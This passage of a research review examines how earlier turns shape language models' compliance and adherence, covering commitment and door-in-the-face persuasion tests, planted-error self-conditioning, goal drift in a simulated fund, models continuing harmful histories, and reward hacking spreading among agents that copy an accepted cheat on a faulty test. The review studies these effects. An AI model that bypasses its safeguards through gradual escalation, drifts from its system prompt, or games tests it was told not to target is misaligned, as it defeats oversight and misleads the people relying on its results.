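Freedman and Fraser controlled for some of this in 1966. One group of women heard about the survey from the caller but weren't asked to take part, so they knew the caller and the topic without having agreed to anything. Another group signed a petition about scenery, so the request they agreed to had nothing to do with driving. The commitment test has neither control, so it shows that granting an earlier request raises compliance, but not which part of the earlier exchange is responsible.

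A plain request with no lead-up is still a good baseline for measuring the size of the effect, and better than some of the others in the experiment. Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, even though the models and substances were the same for every principle. If the published examples are typical, the differences must come from the wording around the request, such as a short story about who is asking. The persuasive prompts for unity, authority, reciprocity and liking all produced less compliance than the 47% for the plain request. Adding praise to a neutral message might therefore work better than the neutral message alone, but worse than simply asking.

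Meincke and colleagues warn against ranking the principles by these results, because the effects varied with how they worded each principle. The warning matters a good deal for the claim that models and people respond to commitment for similar reasons, but less for the claim that commitment works, since commitment produced a gain of 36 points over asking directly.

The commitment test also differs from the human experiments in using an earlier yes that Jordan describes as scripted, meaning that the researchers supplied it. Scripting lets the comparison include every conversation, not just those in which the model was already inclined to help. But the model's agreement is only text labelled as its own, whereas the housewives who answered questions about soap had chosen to do so, and making that choice could have changed how they saw themselves.

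### Nine models after a yes and after a no

In August 2026, Jordan tested a wider set of earlier exchanges on nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The target requests were much milder. Each of the 60 items named a class of institutions and asked for a negative opinion about a real one. To comply, the model only had to pick one. Models often refuse such questions on the grounds that there is no objective answer.

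Each item appeared in four conditions:

1. The model received the target request cold.
2. It first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic.
3. It first received a much larger version of the target request, which asked it to rank every institution in the class, call the ranking objectively correct and insult anyone who disagreed.
4. It first received an equally extreme request that belonged to an item on a different topic.

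Jordan ran each combination of model, item and condition ten times. Two models from other companies graded the final reply without seeing the earlier turns. The reply counted as compliance only if both judged that the model had fully complied. The table gives the results for the first three conditions.

| Model | Cold ask | After a harmless question | After a larger request | Larger request minus cold ask |
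|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% | +36.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% | +25.8 |
| Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% | +16.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% | +13.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% | +5.2 (not significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% | −2.2 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% | −15.5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% | −16.0 |
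| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 |

The harmless question lowered compliance on every model, by 17.8 points on average. Compliance should have risen if any completed exchange made a model more willing, or if discussing a topic made further questions on it seem more acceptable. The drop counts against topic priming as a general explanation for the commitment result, although asking for an opinion is very different from asking for help with a restricted substance.

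GPT-5 mini provides the sharpest contrast, because both experiments used the same version of it. In the commitment test, agreeing to a related restricted request earlier in the conversation raised the share of conversations in which the model did not refuse from 32.7% to 65.8%. In Jordan's experiment, answering a harmless question first lowered its compliance from 46.0% to 11.5%. The experiments used different requests and scoring, and Jordan did not count partial help. Still, the effects are large and in opposite directions, so an earlier helpful reply doesn't by itself make this model more compliant. The topic of that reply and the kind of request it granted must matter.

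The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion. Haiku 4.5 gave the opinion 13.8% of the time after refusing the larger request, compared with 29.8% for a cold ask, so the door-in-the-face technique backfired. A researcher who instead used the 0.3% after a harmless question as the baseline would conclude that the technique works on Haiku 4.5. Jordan calculates that this baseline would change the conclusion for five of the nine models.

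### Separating the refusal from the concession

The door-in-the-face technique made four of Anthropic's five models more likely to give the opinion. It made the fifth less likely to, along with the largest models from OpenAI and Google. These differences don't follow the models' general ability. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the opinion about equally often when asked without an earlier request, but the technique had opposite effects on them.

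The fourth condition helps to explain why. A refused request on another topic puts a refusal into the context, but the next request is not a concession. The total effect of the technique therefore has two parts:

$$\text{total effect} = \underbrace{(P_{\text{unrelated}} - P_{\text{cold}})}_{\text{having just refused}} + \underbrace{(P_{\text{related}} - P_{\text{unrelated}})}_{\text{the concession}}$$

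Each *P* is the rate of compliance in one condition. On Opus 5, refusing an unrelated request raised compliance by 16.8 points, and the concession added 19.7, for a total of 36.5. On Haiku 4.5, the concession also raised compliance, but it was still 16.0 points below the cold ask, so having just refused must have lowered compliance by more than the concession raised it.

The concession had a positive effect on all nine models, from 0.7 to 22.8 points, and the effect was significant on seven. Jordan concludes that this part of the human effect carries over to models in general. That may be too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave the opinion only 1.7% of the time after refusing the larger version, so the concession can't have added more than 1.7 points.

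The models differ in how they respond after refusing an unrelated request. Most became less willing to agree to the next one, just as people who have refused one person's large request tend to turn down a smaller one from somebody else. Opus 5 and Opus 4.5 became more willing. Jordan suggests that an extreme request may make a modest one look reasonable by contrast, which is also one of the competing explanations for the technique in people.

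### Does a model carry on with the policy of its last turn?

Jordan proposes that a model tends to continue the policy its previous turn expressed. If so, whether a smaller request succeeds after a refusal depends on how much the refusal covered. A model that declines to rank every institution because no objective ranking exists can still offer one opinion without contradicting itself. But if it declines to write harmful instructions, a request for a shorter set falls under the same refusal, so the model refuses again.

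A second experiment fits this idea. Jordan collected requests from ten public test sets that a given model sometimes refused and sometimes granted, and wrote a larger version of each. Most of these requests asked for something usable, such as code or instructions. The technique did not significantly raise compliance on any of the six models tested, and it lowered compliance on Opus 5 by 13.3 points. Changing the content of the request had a much larger effect than changing the order. When Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of them on all four attempts.

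The same idea could explain the commitment result. A model that has just helped with a restricted request has expressed a policy of helping with such requests, and the next request falls under that policy. An earlier yes and an earlier no would then affect later answers through the same mechanism, so we wouldn't need self-image to explain the effect of a yes or a sense of obligation to explain the effect of a no.

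The result for the harmless question is harder to explain. All nine models became less willing to answer the next question after answering this one, though they might have been expected to keep answering. Perhaps a neutral factual answer expresses a policy of sticking to neutral facts, which rules out a negative opinion. This is plausible, but it relies on a policy defined after the result was known. Researchers could test the idea more easily if they had to write down what policy a reply expressed before sending the next request.

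Jordan suggests one such test, which would insert the same refusal with and without an offer to do something smaller, to show whether the offer itself affects whether the smaller request succeeds. Some refusals end with such an offer, and the smaller request succeeded more often when the offer covered it. But this association disappeared once the analysis controlled for the type of request and whether the model had really refused the larger one.

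The main results also come from a single family of items, which are all in English and follow one template. A model wrote most of them, and Jordan kept only those that Opus 5 had refused at least once in four attempts. That selection can't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro moved in the opposite direction, but a different kind of question might well divide the models differently. Eight of the nine models can change without notice, so the figures describe them as they were in August 2026.

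Neither experiment tested long conversations. Jordan summarises other research which found that moving gradually from innocuous to harmful requests can make a model much more likely to comply with the harmful ones. Some of these methods succeeded 84% to 94% of the time on average.

### What would count as a counterpart?

A model can show a counterpart of the human effect without having a self-image, provided its behaviour changes under the same conditions. The most distinctive feature of the effect in people is that doing a small favour for one cause can make them more likely to do a larger one two weeks later, for a different person and a different cause. No experiment here has found anything like that in a model. In the commitment test, granting one restricted request made a model much more likely to grant a closely related one straight afterwards, but learning from an example could explain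 that equally well.

A better test would change the earlier exchange one part at a time. For the order-processing agent, the target request might be a staff member asking it to email a customer, which the developer's rule forbids. In one version, the agent would first draft the email for staff to review, which the rule allows. In another, the same draft would arrive in a file, so the agent would have the text in its context without having agreed to write it. In a third, the agent would first do an unrelated favour, such as tidying a stock list. A final group of runs would begin with the target request.

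If the draft in the file made the agent break the rule as often as its own draft did, the agent's agreement would not be the cause. If only its own draft had an effect, that would be evidence for consistency, though perhaps only within emails. The closest match to the people who signed a petition about scenery would be an agent that became more willing to send the email after tidying the stock list, and stayed so after 50,000 tokens of delivery logs. Jordan's harmless question suggests that the favour could just as easily make the agent less willing, but answering a factual question is routine for a model and may be too small a favour to settle this.

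## Do earlier actions in the context shape what an agent does next?

An agent's context fills with its own past actions much faster than a chat assistant's does. By step 200, the order-processing agent can read its 199 earlier actions, each an example of how it handles orders. A good record might therefore help the agent keep following its instructions, while a few early lapses might make later ones more likely.

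### Adding up, a hundred times over

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired 100 five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

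That result alone isn't evidence of wearing down, because small risks add up. If a model gets each turn right with a constant probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* turns without a mistake is *p* to the power *t*. The number of turns at which this chance falls to *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

The chance of a perfect run drops to one half after 69 turns when *p* is 99%, and after 15 turns when *p* is 95.5%.

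Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the model updates its total correctly at a given turn, whether or not the previous total was right. If *p* were constant, turn accuracy would stay level, but it fell over successive turns.

The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the length the same for every share. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to err more when its context contains its own earlier errors.

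Larger models stayed accurate for longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose. This is probably because self-conditioning draws on the same ability as in-context learning. The prompt included correct worked examples for the model to imitate, and a model that is better at continuing a pattern will also be better at continuing a pattern of mistakes.

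Self-conditioning doesn't have to end in collapse. Suppose a model errs on 2% of turns when its history is clean, and each extra percentage point of errors in the history adds *k* points to that rate. In the long run, the share of errors *f* settles where

$$f = 0.02 + kf, \quad \text{so} \quad f = \frac{0.02}{1-k}$$

The error rate settles at 4%, only twice the original, when *k* is 0.5, and at 20% when *k* is 0.9. A tendency to repeat mistakes would therefore be hard to notice if it were weak but would ruin a long task if it were strong. These values are invented, and the real relationship may not be linear.

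Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three tests of agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that about 20% of the failures in GAIA, 33% in WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating an earlier mistake until the run failed. These are rough estimates, because an agent may also repeat a failed action when it cannot find a better one.

### Do models that reason first escape?

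When the Qwen3 models were set to write out their reasoning before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Developers train such models with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for getting a task right and may weaken their tendency to simply continue the text. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it didn't refer to earlier answers.

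Writing out reasoning steps isn't enough by itself to prevent earlier mistakes from leading to more. Gemma3 models instructed to reason step by step still made more mistakes when their history contained more. Their earlier reasoning, including its flaws, stayed in the context. When the researchers deleted it, leaving a history of answers without reasoning, the models stopped reasoning altogether, although the prompt still told them to do so. This is a small but direct case of an agent following its history over an explicit instruction.

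Other evidence suggests that reasoning protects a model less when it has to examine the earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. Performance typically fell by 10% to 20%. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy dropped from 52% to 18% after one failed solution. GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed (89% to 88%), nor did Gemini 3 Pro's.

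Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't restore their accuracy. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, their new answers were also closer in structure to the failed attempt than answers written from scratch were. This result may differ from the running total result because Qwen3 could ignore its old sums, whereas these models had to read the failed solution closely to check it.

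### The same mistake, one to ten times

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) repeated one wrong answer, whereas each wrong answer in the running-total task was a different number. The user asked a question, the history showed the model giving the wrong answer, and the user asked again, up to ten times. In another version, the user suggested the wrong answer once.

The researchers first tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers in the context cut performance by about 40% in programming and 38% in spatial mathematics. Five earlier wrong replies from the model itself cut programming accuracy by 36%, and one wrong suggestion from the user cut it by 45%. In mathematics, the drops were 37% and 39%, respectively. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering and its performance still fell, though the researchers limited its reasoning to 2,048 tokens.

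To test whether repetition mattered, they gave three small open models multiple-choice questions from six tests. Averaged over the tests, one earlier mistake lowered performance by 10% to 42%, depending on the model, and five copies of it by 24% to 62%. The four extra copies added at least 14 percentage points to the drop. The first copy seems to have lowered performance more than each later one did on average, as with the false sentences in Fastowski and Kasneci's experiment.

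When the models erred, they mostly copied the planted wrong answer, and they became more likely to repeat it as the number of copies grew. If a model chose among the three wrong options at random, the planted one would account for a third of its errors. For Gemma 2 9B, it accounted for 70% of errors after two copies, 90% after five and 99% after ten. The researchers had chosen the planted option at random, so it wasn't one the model particularly favoured.

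A model can copy its earlier replies even when they contain no mistakes. Nam and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro open-ended questions from real users, 50 times each, and got an average of 49 different replies per question. The average fell to 34 when the history already contained one of those replies twice, and to 8 when it contained the reply five times. GPT-4.1's replies stayed almost as varied as before.

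The researchers also tested opinions, using 56 controversial claims that a model could support or reject. Without any history, models departed from their usual position less than 5% of the time. This rose to 18% when the user stated the opposite view, and to 28% when the history showed the model itself stating that view, which it had never done.

### A fund manager with two goals

An agent can also work competently towards the wrong goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2025) created the simulated investment fund that Menon and colleagues later used to measure goal drift. The system prompt tells the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then receives emails and news articles that add pressure to pursue the other goal, but none contains an order to switch.

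All four of the older models tested drifted to some extent. Adding a firm reminder of the goal to the system prompt greatly reduced this, and pressure alone then caused little drift. The agents had more trouble when the system prompt told them to pursue profit first and switch to cutting emissions once the fund had reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps in the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, some with a first phase of 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

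Arike and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' earlier actions. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating what it did in every earlier quarter, but an agent that has to switch goals must change what it has been doing. If so, the same tendency to continue a pattern helps the first agent follow its goal and makes it harder for the second to do so. An order-processing agent that has correctly handled 150 queries might be harder to sway than one at the start of its run.

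Arike and colleagues tested whether an agent's earlier actions contribute to later goal drift by altering the first phase of the experiment. When they replaced that phase with one long message that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt explained little of it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with meaningless strings, drift scores rose with the number of strings. They call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not significant. The drift score can also be misleading here, because an agent that copies these strings can't use its trading tools and so gets a high score without pursuing any other goal.

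### Taking over from a weaker agent

Menon and colleagues ran the simulation with newer models, scoring each portfolio from 0 (everything in the right stocks) to 1 (everything in the wrong ones). Suppose the goal is profit, and an agent holds $20 million in high-growth stocks and $80 million in low-emission stocks that will earn little. Its score is

$$GD = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{20-80}{100}\right) = 0.8$$

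Every newer model showed zero or near-zero drift through 30 steps of pressure, while GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had a newer model continue it from step 31 for ten more steps, still under pressure.

The table compares the results with those of two other tests. In the goal-reversal test, a model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal instead. The last column gives the results of a one-time check of whether a model prioritizes the system prompt over the user.

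| Model | After taking over the drifting run | After the goal was reversed | When user and system prompt conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Switched | Followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | Usually named the right goal but pursued it poorly | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
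| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard | Drifted | Switched | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | Usually named the right goal but pursued it poorly | Mostly switched | Did better than the standard version |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard | Did not return reliably | Kept to the old goal | Mostly followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifted | Kept to the old goal | Third best, after the two GPT models |

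These models had not drifted from their instructions after 30 steps of emails and news, but several did when they took over from an agent that had complied with those emails for 30 steps. Every model took over from the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the models might rank differently with another history.

Part of the remaining drift came from stock that nobody had sold. If the new agent in the example above puts $10 million a quarter into high-growth stocks and sells nothing, after ten quarters it will hold $120 million in the right stocks and $80 million in the wrong ones. If prices haven't changed, its score will still be 0.4, even though every purchase served the goal. Many models did something like this when they took over a run in which the goal had changed partway through. In one run, Qwen3-235B wrote that it had no explicit orders to sell.

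Menon and colleagues count this as drift, because the system prompt told agents to put the whole budget, including existing investments, towards the goal. That is fair, but an agent can fail to undo its predecessor's mistakes without adopting its predecessor's goal. Arike and colleagues had also found that agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them. In the longest version of the takeover, only GPT-5.1 consistently got its score down to zero within ten steps.

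The goal-reversal test used each model's own history. After the goal changed, the context contained a system prompt demanding low emissions, followed by 15 quarters in which the agent appeared to have ignored it. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept buying for profit. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually identified the conflict. In one run, it wrote "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" and then planned to sell everything.

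Reasoning helped Sonnet here, but Gemini 2.5 Flash switched with or without it. In the takeovers, reasoning models generally did better than standard ones, but only the two from OpenAI recovered fully. Reasoning seems to help a model identify its goal more than act on it.

The last column of the table predicts the other two poorly, and not only for Qwen3-235B. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually gave way to the user, but it switched goals reliably. One explanation is that a contradictory message is an instruction, which a model can rank below another instruction, while a record of past trades doesn't instruct the agent to do anything. A rule about whose instructions come first therefore gives the agent no reason to disregard the record.

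The takeovers caused less drift in a second simulation, in which agents ordered the patient queue in an emergency department. The system prompt told them to put insured patients first, but they received reports of deaths and complaints that put pressure on them to order patients by medical need instead. Drift was measured as the share of patient pairs in the wrong order. After taking over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift.

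This may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Some goals may also influence models more strongly than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports more drift in one direction than the other in realistic programming tasks, and lists the model's values, pressure, and accumulated context as likely factors.

### When the record contains wrongdoing

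*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether 17 models would continue plainly harmful conduct, a more serious failure than continuing to buy the wrong stocks. Each of the 100 scenarios, set in fields such as finance and healthcare, listed three harmful actions already taken and offered two safe and two harmful next steps. Where possible, the models had to choose without reasoning first.

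Under a neutral system prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never chose a harmful step. DeepSeek V4 Pro chose one in 48% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76%, though Gemini's rate fell to 47% when the options appeared in other orders. No model was tested with a harmless history under the neutral prompt, so we can't tell how many of these harmful choices were due to the history.

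When the system prompt also required consistency with past conduct, the three models that had never chosen a harmful step chose one in 91% to 98% of scenarios. With the same requirement but a harmless history, no model did so in more than 8%. This is a serious weakness, but the models were following an instruction to continue the pattern, so it doesn't show adherence wearing down. Smaller models from OpenAI and Anthropic mostly avoided harmful steps, which fits Sinha and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models are better at extending whatever pattern they find.

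An agent may also read about another agent's misconduct. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. Vaid instructed them not to write code aimed at the test and to report any task they couldn't complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which reasons before it acts. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

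A single accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, and three raised it to 94%. For gpt-5.6-terra, the corresponding rates were 17%, 58% and 68%. The first cheat accounted for most of the increase in both models, which suggests that repetition was not the main cause.

Vaid considers whether the word "accepted" works as permission or the cheat simply shows agents a method that passes, and there is evidence for both. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still copied code that they knew had been rejected. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. Reasoning had kept models from repeating their mistakes in the running-total task, but here it let them treat the record as evidence of what the rules allowed in practice.

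Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' code. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This happened on only one of two problems; on the other, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, although Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

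### Its own past, or any pattern in view?

An agent might keep acting as it has before because it tends to stay consistent with what it takes to be its own past, much as people are thought to do after granting a small request. Or it might continue any pattern in its context, whoever produced it. If the first explanation is right, the same content should have more effect when the model believes the content is its own.

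Most of these experiments can't distinguish the readings. The trades shown to GPT-4o-mini and the sums planted by Sinha and colleagues came from elsewhere, but the context presented them as the agent's own earlier turns. A model that tends to act consistently with its past would follow them just as it would follow its real earlier turns. The experiments that help distinguish the readings keep the content the same and change only whether it is attributed to the agent or to someone else.

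Several of these studies support the first reading, at least for answers and opinions. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave models an argument against their answer. Models changed their answer more often when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session. The share of changed answers rose in all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that models defended a planted moral judgement more often when it was presented as their own. The difference was large in older models and much smaller in newer ones.

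In the best comparison for actions, agents were more likely to copy a teammate's cheat than their own. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat, presented either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied it when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 did when it was presented as their own. Consistency with their own past actions can't explain this difference. Agents may have taken a teammate's accepted work as better evidence of what the team tolerated.

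Models also repeat things that nobody would feel committed to. Arike and colleagues' agents seem to have imitated meaningless strings, and *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that errors and quirks of style spread from a model's earlier replies to its later ones. Continuing a pattern explains these cases more simply than a wish to be consistent does, so it accounts for more of the evidence. Ownership has a further effect, which shows up mainly in stated views and may be fading as models improve.

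One of Vaid's results fits both readings. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem with an empty team record, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. The fresh agent had neither past actions of its own to be consistent with nor cheating code in its context to imitate.

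## Is the cause repetition, or only length?

In early experiments on long conversations, repetition, length and distance from the instructions increased together, so the experiments could show that adherence fell but not why.

### Fading attention to the system prompt

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt. One might have to reply in French and the other to sound joyful. For each round, the researchers then replaced the partner's message with a fixed question and used a short program to score the new answer, for example by estimating how likely it was to be in French. LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its system prompt over the eight rounds, and GPT-3.5 drifted too. LLaMA2 also began to follow its partner's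 system prompt, although it had read only the partner's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that the models were paying less attention to their instructions. When a model writes a token, each attention head divides its attention among all the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1. The system prompt's total share is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|s|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

where |*s*| is the number of tokens in the system prompt and α is the share that token *i* receives when the context is *t* tokens long. A head that spread its attention evenly would give a 100-token system prompt 10% of it in a context of 1,000 tokens and 2.5% in a context of 4,000. The share would fall with each new token, whoever wrote it.

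In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, by contrast, the system prompt's share stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. The researchers explain this with a simplified mathematical model in which the internal representations of a model's own words stay close to those of the text it is continuing, while those of another speaker's words can be quite different. By this explanation, a thousand tokens from a user would weaken a system prompt more than a thousand tokens from the model.

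The evidence that fading attention causes the drift is limited. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they observed only a correlation between the two. They illustrate the fading with one attention head in 12 conversations, using a model a tenth the size of the one whose drift they measured. They improved adherence by artificially increasing attention to the system prompt, but this could help even if something else caused the drift.

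Fading attention also doesn't explain why LLaMA2 started following its partner's instruction. A simpler explanation is that the joyful messages served as examples, since models tend to continue patterns in their context. So even this short conversation combined growing length with a kind of repetition.

### Does drift keep growing?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levelled off as conversations lengthened. If attention to the system prompt kept fading, drift should have kept growing. In one test, open models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, such as using exactly three bullet points and a formal tone. The user kept asking for things that conflicted with the rules, such as a personal anecdote.

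The researchers measured drift as *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which they used as an example of a model that keeps to the goal. *D* is 0 when two models assign the same probabilities, and it rises as their probabilities move apart. They describe its course from one turn to the next as

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

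Here *g* is the systematic change in drift, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of any correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If there are no corrections and a straight line approximates *g*, the change in one turn is

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \eta_t$$

Drift stops changing, on average, when *a* + *bD* equals zero, which gives the equilibrium

$$D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.202 and *b* was −1.432, so the equilibrium is about 20.4. If drift starts at 10 and there is no noise, the equation predicts 24.9 on the next turn, then 18.5, 21.2 and 20.0. Each turn overshoots the equilibrium, but the remaining gap is 43% as large as the one before.

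The fitted line is weaker evidence of a stabilising force than it seems. If nothing pulled drift back and each turn's score were a random draw around an average of 15, the score after a 20 would still be 5 points lower on average, because 20 was unusually high. A line fitted to such changes would have *a* = 15 and *b* = −1. For Llama-3.1-70B, the researchers found almost the same values, *a* = 15.5 and *b* = −1.05.

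The equation also fails in one of the paper's own cases, Llama-3.1-8B with added reminders, where *b* is −2.44. With that slope, drift never settles, because each turn puts it on the opposite side of the equilibrium and 44% farther away. An eight-turn run provides only seven changes to fit, which may be part of the problem.

The main observation, that drift stayed within a band over eight turns, doesn't depend on the fitted line. Drift also stayed within a band in conversations where models played the customers of a shop or an airline. That counts against a steady, rapid decline, but conversations of eight to ten turns are weak evidence of how an agent behaves at step 200. A model could also have a high *D* without breaking a rule, because *D* measures how far its wording departs from GPT-4.1's.

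### The same length, with good and bad precedents

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, measured rule-breaking directly, in conversations of up to 50 turns. Their test, VerIFY, has 28 rules that a program can check, such as starting each response with "Indeed" or never using the word "hate". The user states a rule in the first message. Prewritten exchanges on other subjects follow, and the last message gives the model a chance to obey or break the rule.

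The researchers prepared three versions of each conversation. They edited the model's earlier replies to all obey the rule in one version and all break it in another, and left them unchanged in the third. The table shows how often two of the four models tested then obeyed the rule in conversations made up of general-knowledge questions and answers.

| Model | Earlier replies | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
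|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 70B | All obeyed the rule | 83.2% | 82.1% | 77.5% |
| Llama3 70B | Left as they were | 62.5% | 52.9% | 49.3% |
| Llama3 70B | All broke the rule | 58.9% | 31.1% | 16.1% |
| Gemma2 27B | All obeyed the rule | 77.1% | 68.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemma2 27B | Left as they were | 70.0% | 66.1% | 56.1% |
| Gemma2 27B | All broke the rule | 54.6% | 47.5% | 42.5% |

At 50 turns, the obedient and disobedient versions averaged 4,745 and 4,865 tokens, so length can hardly explain the 61-point gap between Llama3 70B's scores on them. Going from 10 to 50 turns lowered the model's score by less than six points when its earlier replies had obeyed the rule. The drop was almost 43 points when they had broken it, but the number of rule-breaking replies had also risen from 9 to 49.

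Gemma2 27B, by contrast, lost 12 to 14 points of adherence between 10 and 50 turns whether the earlier replies had obeyed the rule or broken it. At every length, its adherence was 21 to 23 points lower when the earlier replies had broken the rule. For this model, conversation length and earlier rule-breaking seem to have had largely separate effects.

Llama3 70B could also pick up a rule from earlier replies alone. In another version, the user never stated the rule, but all the earlier replies were edited to follow it. At 50 turns, the model followed style rules 58% of the time, compared with 3% when the earlier replies were unedited.

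These results don't completely isolate length, because the rule moved further from the final message as the conversation grew. The models are also old, and the longest conversations averaged fewer than 5,000 tokens. The rules came from the user, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would have followed a system prompt more reliably.

### Real work compared with filler

*CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from longer and more realistic interactions, drawn from 57 sessions in which people had used programming agents for real work. The longest test used a session with 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps. At 12 points, the researchers copied the agent's context, gave the copy to a model, asked it an unrelated question, and then discarded the copy so that the question didn't become part of the session.

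They were looking for persona drift, a change in how a model presents itself. Asked for its favourite programming language in a new chat, a model might reply that it has no preferences. After hours of coding, it might answer "Python". Another model scored the answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully like an assistant). For comparison, each model also answered after reading filler, which was meaningless placeholder text with the same number of characters and turns as the real session. The drift gap is

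$$\Delta = \text{score after filler} - \text{score after real session}$$

so a positive gap means that the real session changed the model's manner more than an equal amount of filler did.

The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of 23 models. It averaged 0.83 for Claude Haiku 4.5 over the 12 points but was close to zero for Claude Opus 4.1. Length alone can't explain these gaps, since the filler was just as long. In tests across more sessions, text from an unrelated session or a shuffled version of the real one had about as much effect as the real session. The effect apparently came from the context containing real work, and the order of events made little difference.

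The drift also appeared early. Some models changed almost immediately and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed. Across all 57 sessions, the drift was present a tenth of the way through and declined slightly after that. In this analysis the models read a fixed-size window of text, so their context didn't grow as a session went on, but the pattern was the same with untruncated text. Summarising the context didn't restore the original manner. Over 169 summaries, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03.

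The size of the drift is much less certain than its timing. The main judge measured an average gap of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5 across all sessions. However, the five judge models disagreed even about the gap's direction, and their combined estimate was about 1% of the scale. They agreed more on which models drifted most. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had a gap near zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between.

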